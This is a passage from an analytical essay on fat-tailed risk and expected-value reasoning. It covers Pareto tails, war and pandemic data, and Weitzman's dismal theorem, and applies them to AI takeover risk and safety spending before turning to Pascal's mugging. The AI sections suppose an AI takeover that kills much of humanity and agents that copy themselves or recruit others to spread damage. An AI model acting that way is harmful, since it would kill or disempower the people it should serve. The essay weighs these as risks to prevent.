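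The standard model of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a value X exceeds some level x is

P(X > x) = (L / x)^α,

where L is the smallest possible value and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly large values become rare. Doubling x always divides the probability by 2^α, which is 8 if α is 3 and just over 2 if α is 1.1. Height behaves very differently. Going from two to four standard deviations above the average makes a person about 700 times rarer, and going from four to eight makes them about 50 billion times rarer.

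If α is above 1, the average of the whole distribution is αL / (α − 1), and the average of all cases above a level x is αx / (α − 1). The top 1 percent of cases start at L × 0.01^(−1/α). Multiplying their average by 0.01 and dividing by the overall average gives their share of the expected total:

share of the top 1 percent = 0.01^((α − 1)/α).

| α | Average, as a multiple of the smallest value | Share of the top 1 percent | Chance that a case is over 100 times the smallest value | Average of the other 99 percent, compared with the true average |
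|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 96% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 1 in 1,000 | 79% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 1 in 160 | 35% |

If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Any actual sample still has a finite average, but that average tends to grow without limit as the sample gets larger.

The last column shows why a past without extreme accidents can be so misleading. Suppose accidents of some kind cost at least $1 million each and α is 1.1, so the true average is $11 million. An insurer with records of 50 accidents has a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of never having seen one from the top 1 percent. If it hasn't, the accidents in its records will average about $3.8 million. Records that do include such an accident show about $22 million on average, so the errors would cancel out over many insurers. But we have only one history, and it is more likely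 than not to lack such an accident. If α were 3, missing the top 1 percent would lower the average by only 4 percent.

### Wars and pandemics

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each caused more than 3,000 casualties. Casualties were scaled to today's world population, so a war that killed 1 percent of humanity in the year 800 counts as killing 1 percent of the 2015 population. The tail exponent α was about 0.6, a tail so fat that the average appeared to be infinite.

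The average can't be infinite, because a war can't kill more people than exist. But no recorded conflict has killed more than 19 percent of humanity, so the data look like data from a distribution with no upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population moved to infinity, fitted a fat tail to the stretched data, and converted the result back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties on the adjusted scale, the recorded average was 17.7 million, and they estimated the true average at 36.9 million.

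They also looked at the claim, made by Steven Pinker and others, that war has declined. Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties, unadjusted for population, came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts happen at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is e^(−60/93), or 52 percent. Sixty years of relative peace is therefore very weak evidence that the world has become safer, though it isn't evidence that the danger has stayed the same either.

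Pandemics show the same pattern. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, list 72 outbreaks since 429 BC that killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death alone caused almost 40 percent of the deaths, and the four worst outbreaks together caused about four-fifths. After allowing for extremes that the record probably lacks, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average is about 7 million.

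The shape of the tail is open to dispute. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a lognormal distribution, whose average is finite, also fits the data well. The lognormal makes the very worst pandemics less likely than a Pareto tail does. But even when impossible death tolls above the world's population are excluded, Corral's fitted curve has an average of about 11 million, which is also far above the recorded 4.9 million.

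### The dispute over point forecasts

In 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues complained that forecasts of COVID-19 had failed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because a single number describes a fat-tailed quantity poorly even if it turns out to be right.

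Their main reason is that forecasting an average relies on sample averages settling down as data accumulate. If α is 1 or less, there is no finite average for them to settle on. If α is between 1 and 2, they may settle too slowly to be useful, and Taleb and colleagues suggest treating anything up to 2.5 as impossible to forecast in practice. In their example of an "80/20" distribution, where about a fifth of the cases make up four-fifths of the total, it would take 10^14 observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations can for a normal distribution.

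Exponential growth makes the problem worse by magnifying small forecasting errors. An outbreak that grows by 10 percent a day for 100 days becomes about 14,000 times as large, while one that grows by 12 percent a day becomes about 84,000 times as large. A forecaster who expects 10 percent when the true rate is 12 percent could underestimate the deaths by a factor of six.

Taleb and colleagues recommend studying the tail itself, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for extreme sea levels instead of average ones. They criticize forecasting tournaments as a "masquerade" because tournaments reward people for judging whether something will happen and ignore how large it will be. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the example of a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall. If the market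 has a 70 percent chance of rising by 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling by 10 percent, the bet is sensible because the market falls by 2.3 percent on average.

The mathematics behind this is simple. If K is a threshold, such as a million deaths, the expected loss from events above it is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from K to infinity.

The first term treats every event above the threshold as if it were exactly at the threshold, and the integral adds the excess. With a Pareto tail, their sum is α / (α − 1) times the first term. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 2 percent chance to a war that kills more than a million people. The first term is then 20,000 expected deaths, and the full figure is 30,000 if α is 3 or 220,000 if α is 1.1. The forecasters' skill at estimating the 2 percent doesn't help anyone choose between those two figures.

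In *False Dichotomy Alert*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who developed the tournaments, and two colleagues replied that the tournaments were not designed to measure tails (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). Their aim was to help intelligence analysts with questions that would be resolved soon and had probabilities between 10 and 90 percent. They see the two approaches as complementary, because better forecasters can detect more real threats with fewer false alarms, and people who worry about extremes can argue for a more sensitive alarm. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch 84 percent of real threats also raise the alarm in 50 percent of harmless cases, while ordinary forecasters who catch the same share of threats do so in 67 percent.

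Tetlock and colleagues also argue that people who want precautions can't avoid estimating probabilities. Somebody can invent a worst-case story about any technology, including the Large Hadron Collider. If nobody may ask how likely these stories are, any one of them is enough to block a technology. They ask what a sensible president would have done in 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1 to 10 percent. But they concede that their methods probably help less as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping.

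Taleb and Tetlock also disagree about their joint 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, which distinguished yes-or-no bets from exposures whose size varies. Tetlock thinks the paper recognised the two approaches as complementary. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) insist in *The Probability Conflation* that the paper's position was the exact opposite.

In their rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues add that a change in the distribution can make large events rarer but much worse, so the probability of passing a threshold can fall while the expected damage rises. Small errors in probability can also correspond to large errors in size. With α at about 0.6, as for pandemics, halving the probability of an outbreak roughly triples the corresponding size. With α at 3, the size rises by only about a quarter. They also doubt that anyone would act differently if forecasters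 refined their estimate of the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent.

Taleb is right that a good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that someone can judge the size of a disaster. But the rejoinder's claim that skill at yes-or-no questions provides "no information" about expected damage is too strong. If the shape of the tail stays the same, halving the probability of passing the threshold also halves the expected damage above it. A government deciding how much to spend on pandemic defences needs to know both how likely a pandemic is and how bad it could get.

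### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Ignorance can also produce fat tails. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed how in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), with a result he called the dismal theorem.

The argument starts with how economists value consumption, meaning everything people use and enjoy. They usually assume that losing a dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one. A common formula for the wellbeing that people get from consumption c is

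u(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is above 1, wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

This causes no trouble if the uncertainty has a known, thin-tailed shape. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, and everyone knows its spread. Then, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls much faster than their harm grows, so the expected loss is finite.

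But people have to estimate the spread from limited experience. If you are sure that the standard deviation is 1, a fall of more than 5 units has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If you admit a 10 percent chance that the standard deviation is really 3, the chance of such a fall rises to about 1 in 200. Almost all of the danger now comes from the possibility that your model is wrong. The averaging Weitzman has in mind, over every possible spread, produces a distribution with fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin enough to keep the expected loss finite, because the losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

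*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, by the climate economist William Nordhaus (2010), gives a simpler version that makes this last step easier to see. It assumes that the probability density of very low consumption, c, is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Each tenfold fall in consumption then makes an outcome 10^(k + 1) times rarer and 10^(η − 1) times worse. If k is 1 and η is 3.5, the outcome becomes 100 times rarer but 316 times worse, so each further tenfold fall adds about three times as much expected loss as the one before, and the total is infinite. If k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, the outcome becomes 316 times rarer but only 32 times worse, so each further fall adds less than the one before, and the total is finite.

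So the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat compared with people's dislike of risk, and Nordhaus found that past collapses in consumption don't seem to have tails that fat. His more basic objection is to the assumption that wellbeing can fall without limit. If an asteroid might destroy humanity and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's assumption implies that people should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Nobody would, so Nordhaus suggests treating the loss of everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also points out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they wouldn't affect which policy is best.

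Weitzman knew he needed a limit, and he proposed one that resembles the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death. With Weitzman's limit, the expected loss is finite, but it depends heavily on the value placed on civilisation, which is presumably very large and which nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count when people make decisions.

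Both economists accepted that tails can matter a great deal even when the expected loss is finite. Weitzman roughly guessed that, if governments acted only gradually, warming had a 5 percent chance of eventually exceeding 10°C and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 20°C. He called such figures "wildly-uncertain", but anyone who thought the chances were even a fraction as high would have good reason to worry more about the tail than about the most likely amount of warming.

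### Applying the mathematics to AI

A takeover either happens or it doesn't, so estimating its probability is the kind of yes-or-no forecast that Taleb accepts for elections or for whether a patient survives. The number of deaths among people now alive could still range from few to all of them, but it can't exceed about 8 billion. If the chance of takeover is 5 percent, the expected number of deaths can't be more than 400 million. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, which lowers the expected number to 200 million. These figures differ by a factor of two, whereas changing α from 3 to 1.1 changed the expected deaths in the war example by a factor of seven. So most of the argument against relying on a single probability doesn't apply to takeover.

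Forecasters also can't use the methods that Cirillo and Taleb applied to wars and pandemics. Those methods estimate a tail exponent from a series of past extremes, and there have been no AI takeovers. Extrapolating from small AI accidents wouldn't work either if a takeover would be a dragon king, an extreme event whose causes differ from those of smaller events.

The mathematics of fat tails is much more relevant to the total harm from AI accidents of all sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's 62 percent chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage doesn't indicate how far the damage might exceed that threshold. If the costs of accidents that cost at least $100 billion follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3, the average is $150 billion, and one accident in a million costs more than $10 trillion. If α = 1.1, the average is $1.1 trillion, and one in 160 costs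 more than $10 trillion.

Nobody knows how fat the tail of AI harms is, but there are reasons to expect a fairly fat one. Taleb and colleagues note that fat tails come from processes that multiply, while processes that add up tend to be harmless by comparison. Harm from self-driving car crashes mostly adds up, since one crash rarely causes another. But a flaw in a model that runs in millions of copies could cause failures everywhere at once, and agents that can copy themselves or recruit other agents could spread damage much as a virus does. However, a company can switch off or repair all copies of a faulty model at once, which nobody can do with a virus.

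If the tail is fat, the short record of AI accidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose AI causes a trillion-dollar disaster once every 50 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT would be e^(−4/50), or 92 percent. If such disasters came once every 500 years on average, the chance would be 99 percent, so four years without one is little evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

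Weitzman's point about uncertain models applies only partly to takeover. Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong can raise a very low estimate of the probability of takeover or lower a very high one, but the average over several models stays finite because a probability can't exceed 1. When losses have no upper limit, uncertainty about their spread tends to raise the expected loss rather than lower it.

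The infinite expected loss therefore doesn't apply to takeover unless we assume that losing humanity's future is infinitely bad. That assumption faces Nordhaus's asteroid objection, because it implies that we should spend almost everything to prevent a takeover even if its probability is 10^(−1,000,000). If the loss is finite, takeover adds its probability multiplied by the size of the loss to the expected loss. The limit of 8 billion counts only deaths among people now alive, and including future generations could make the loss far larger.

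## Weighing a small chance of catastrophe by expected value

To decide how to respond to an expected loss, people need to know how much of it they could avoid and at what price. The expected-value argument for acting on a small risk has four premises:

1. An AI takeover would be an extreme loss.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Some action that people could take would lower that probability.
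4. The action costs less than the expected loss it avoids.

If all four are true, people who want the best result on average should take the action. In symbols, they should act if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C,

where p₀ is the probability of takeover without the action, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of the action, including any benefits that people give up.

The expected value of a precaution depends on how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe. Suppose one person thinks a takeover is 50 percent likely whatever anyone does, while another thinks it is 1 percent likely and that a $10 billion research programme would halve the risk. Only the second person has a reason to pay for the programme. The level of risk still limits the possible benefit, since no action can lower a risk of 0.01 percent by more than 0.01 percentage points.

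The American judge Richard Posner applied this approach to extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), Posner used the monetary value of lives to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid various existential risks.

### What one percentage point is worth

People already trade money against small risks of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that US agencies mostly infer this value from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend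 to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

At $10 million per life, lowering everyone's risk of death by 1 percentage point is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a person. Lowering it by 0.1 points is worth $10,000. The United States produces about $85,000 per person each year, so a full point is worth more than a year's output and a tenth of a point about six weeks' output. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years away, Americans could spread the $100,000 over that time, at roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

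The $100,000 is probably more than people would pay. Agencies derive the value of a life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a reduction of a full percentage point is 100 times as large. People who had already paid for most of that reduction would be poorer and less willing to pay for the rest.

The calculation also counts only deaths. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, as Redwood Research guesses, cutting the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point cuts each person's risk of death by half a percentage point, which is worth $50,000. The survivors would presumably have paid something to keep control of their future, but wage studies can't measure how much.

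Spending 1 percent of US output every year for ten years on a programme would cost about $8,500 a person in total. The programme would break even if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. How hard that is depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

| Risk of death without the programme | Share of the risk that the programme must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85% |
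| 5% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.01% | Cannot break even |

Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent but expects the programme to remove only a thousandth of that risk should value the programme at $2,000 a person and oppose it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5 percent but expects the programme to remove a third of that risk should value the programme at nearly $17,000 a person and support it.

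### How much to spend

Jones builds this reasoning into a model. In his baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of national output spent halves the remaining removable risk. People value their lives at $10 million, benefit less from each extra dollar as they get richer, and ignore future generations. The best choice in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

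| Change to the baseline | Best spending, as a share of yearly output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, in which the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 percent of its output responding to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, though Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

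These results look much too high. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs 1.58 years of output, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count the sacrifice only once per decade, even though people would make it every year. With the sacrifice counted every year, the baseline case would not justify any spending, since even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. But if the risk were 5 percent, spending a year's output would cut it by 1.25 percentage points. That is worth $125,000 a person and costs $85,000, so a very large programme would still be worth its cost.

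Jones's simpler claim still holds after this correction. If spending could entirely remove a 1 percent risk, it would be worth at most about 5 percent of output a year for 20 years. He told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

The model also assumes that safety is very expensive. If halving the removable risk costs a year of US output, about $28 trillion, then the first $1 billion removes only about one part in 40,000 of that risk. Some cheap measures could remove far more risk per dollar and might be worth funding even if spending trillions would be a waste.

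Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should pay for specific measures. They count a catastrophe as global only if it kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the forecasting surveys use. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a 17 percent chance of such a catastrophe over the next century. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.85 percent per decade, and each American has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying this way in the next ten years.

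Shulman and Thornley's package includes vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 180,000 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They discount this by 7 percent a year for ten years, on the cautious assumption that the government pays everything upfront and the benefits come only at the end. The result is $646 billion, well above the cost. If the reduction is 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, and the other assumptions are less cautious, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

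The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but they admit that they don't fully defend it.

AI is also only a small part of the package. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest goes to pandemic measures, which they think would be worth the cost just for preventing outbreaks like COVID-19. So the package could pass the test even if its AI measures were useless.

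By the same cautious method, the AI measures alone would be worth $10 billion if they lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Someone who puts this decade's risk from AI at 1 percent would need to believe that the spending cuts that risk by about 1/650. This is a low bar, and it is a better argument for funding AI safety research than the total for the whole package.

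Whether a safety measure is worth buying also depends on who pays. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the United States shouldn't buy it alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost should. AI companies have an even weaker incentive to pay for safety, because they keep the profits from taking risks while everyone else bears most of the danger.

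### What caution costs

The biggest drawback of slowing AI down could be the delay to its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth, assuming that incomes grow by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it. The answer depends mainly on η, which, as in Weitzman's argument, measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. If η is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so people who already live comfortably gain little from even infinite wealth.

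The table gives the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| η | Incomes grow by 10% a year | Incomes become infinite at once | Incomes grow by 10% a year and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the last column, AI halves the yearly risk of death from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. In this model, extra years of life don't have the diminishing returns that extra money has. Someone with an η of 2 who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent should therefore reject AI that only makes people richer, but accept AI that also doubles their life expectancy.

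These cutoffs are based on a choice between using AI now and giving it up completely. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for economic growth without AI. In this extended model, the case for accepting high levels of risk is weaker.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence went well, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching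 it if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the cutoff is 33 percent.

This calculation treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40 years. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and his later models account for this reluctance.

Never launching is also an easy alternative to improve on, so most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about when to launch. In its basic timing model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but people keep dying during the wait. If that proportion is a tenth, the best delay is 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50 percent, eight months for 20 percent, and zero for 5 percent. In each case, the best time to launch is as soon as the risk is no higher than about 19 percent, because below that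 level another year of safety work would save fewer people than would die during the year.

This threshold is too high because the model has too many people dying early on. It uses a constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of humanity. Most people are young enough that their risk of death is well below 2.5 percent now and will be much higher later. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6 percent, and the best delay for a starting risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to about 11 years. The best delay is actually somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it is still several years.

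In many scenarios in Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is to develop the AI system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. He also notes that self-interest would lead people to disagree about the timing. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while young people with comfortable lives would lose less by waiting.

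In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" under present circumstances. A LessWrong commenter on the paper complained that the calculation assumes away almost all moral and practical problems, and expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't claim it is correct to consider only the interests of existing people, but that this may be part of a more plausible view.

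Forecasts of AI's benefits are much more modest than a 1,400-year life. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports its expert panel's forecasts from June and July 2026. The median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. With rapid progress, advanced economies would grow by 5 percent that year, more than twice their recent rate. The panel expected life satisfaction to barely change in either case.

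The panel earlier gave median estimates of 10 percent and 2 percent for the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 in the same two scenarios. Raising the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by 8 percentage points adds at least 64 million expected deaths. At 1.15 million lives saved a year from the three diseases, it would take 56 years to offset those deaths. The benefits would be much larger if they included longer lives and higher incomes, and the expected deaths would be much higher if the catastrophe killed most of humanity. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if governments deliberately slowed AI down, because the slow scenario might be safer for other reasons.

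Delay could also leave people exposed to other catastrophes that advanced AI would help prevent. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 0.8 percent per decade. Even if superintelligence would eliminate both risks, a ten-year delay would make humanity safer overall if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The required reduction would be larger if existing AI systems made pandemics or wars more likely during the delay, which Bostrom considers possible.

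### What future generations add

The spending calculations above leave out nearly everyone who hasn't been born yet. If humanity died out, later generations would never exist, and someone who counts this as a loss will want to pay more to prevent it. If they count nine future lives for every present one, the total loss is ten times as large, and the programme that costs $8,500 a person breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.0085 percentage points instead of 0.085. If they count a million future lives for every present one, the programme breaks even with a reduction of less than one in a billion. At this point the argument starts to look like fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of a huge outcome outweighs any certain good.

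Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't rely on this argument. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Those who accept it might have to support extreme measures that voters wouldn't tolerate for long, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley expect policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much, and voters could accept these policies because they serve voters' own interests.

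Their package passes the test even without counting future generations. By their cautious figures, it is worth $517 billion to Americans who are already alive, because those people account for about 80 percent of the life-years it would save. Counting people who aren't alive yet also makes little difference to the case for cheap AI safety research.

Counting future generations matters more when the delay is long. If superintelligence could save the lives of people alive now, a 50-year delay would be terrible for them, because most would die waiting. But 50 years is a small part of the future for someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Bostrom showed in 2003 that on this view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

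Future generations also matter when assessing a takeover that most people survive. If AI systems took control and treated people well, few people would die, so a calculation based on the value of a statistical life would show almost no loss. Much of the harm would be that humans could never again decide their own future. People alive now would suffer some of that harm, and so would every later generation.

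Counting future people can favour either caution or risk. When Jones gives much more weight to them, the largest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI makes everyone infinitely rich and η is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because longer lives would benefit every later generation too. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population eventually doubles, so someone who cares only about total wellbeing would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction for this. This conclusion again assumes that the only alternative to taking the risk now is never getting the benefits. If a safer system could deliver the same medical advances 20 years later, taking the risk now would give future generations almost nothing.

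### Whether known actions lower the risk

The premise that some action would lower the risk may be the weakest of the four. Jones assumes a formula for how spending reduces risk, and Shulman and Thornley rely on their judgement. Nobody has measured how much any safety measure lowers the chance of a takeover, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Some safety measures might even raise the risk of catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, but that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept higher ones. It also concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company refuses to release a system with a 40 percent chance of killing everyone but would release one with a 20 percent chance. A technique that halves the danger would lead the company to release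 the system, raising the actual risk from zero to 20 percent.

Bostrom lists many ways that pausing AI development could backfire. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Development could move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Computers and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances much more abruptly once it ends. Enforcing a pause might also require a government with dangerous powers over its citizens. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He also accepts that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

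If a measure has a chance q of lowering the risk by a points, and otherwise raises it by b points, the average reduction is

q × a − (1 − q) × b.

A measure with a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 percentage point and a 40 percent chance of raising it by 1 point lowers it by 0.2 points on average. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $20,000 per person. If the bad outcome raised the risk by 2 points instead, the measure would raise the risk by 0.2 points on average, and people should reject it even if it cost nothing. Someone can therefore be very worried about takeover, think a policy will probably help, and still be right to oppose it.

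This uncertainty makes information valuable. In one of Bostrom's models, people don't know how dangerous a new system is, but they can test it repeatedly. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time. People launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing improved the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent. The gains are small partly because he assumed that tests are infrequent and often miss danger. They also depend on developers being willing to delay a system that fails.

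## Objections to letting very small probabilities decide

If the loss is large enough, expected value reasoning favours even a safety measure that hardly lowers the risk of takeover. Many philosophers think this reasoning goes wrong when the probabilities are this small, and that a sensible person would at some point stop following it.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky introduced the standard example in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if you refuse. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if you value each of those lives even slightly, paying has the higher expected value unless you are almost inconceivably sure of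 the lie.

Assigning lower probabilities to more extreme threats does not easily avoid the problem. Common formal versions of Occam's razor give lower probabilities to hypotheses with longer descriptions. If a threat states its number of victims in Knuth's up-arrow notation, adding an arrow makes the description only one character longer, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number of victims grows enormously.

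Bostrom's version, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), is a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his weapon and offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a reward instead. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) retells the story. The mugger claims magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in exchange for Pascal's wallet. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that this is true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet. If he had given a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more days to compensate.

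Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal should also consider all the muggers he hasn't met, since some other magical being might reward people who keep their wallets. If such possibilities are as likely and as valuable as the mugger's offer, they cancel it out, but they would have to cancel very precisely. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls it suspiciously convenient to assume that the possibilities always cancel when the rewards are infinite. If the rewards are finite but vast, a slight imbalance is enough to revive the problem.

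A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, involves no magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint, on the grounds that everyday actions have a minuscule but real chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. This is closer to some arguments about existential risk, because the stakes are plausible and only the connection between the action and the outcome is far-fetched.

### Fanaticism and the devil's offer

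Pascal loses his wallet because he accepts fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it roughly as follows. For any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that

a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

If value has no upper limit, maximizing expected value implies fanaticism, the view that any certain gain is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough gain. However small the probability ε, an ε chance of gaining V is better than gaining v for certain whenever V is greater than v / ε. For example, a one in a billion chance of saving more than a billion lives would be better than saving one life for certain.

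This principle is hard to reject without rejecting something else that seems obvious. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9 percent of the time. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and cuts the probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades she has a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and she dies that night.

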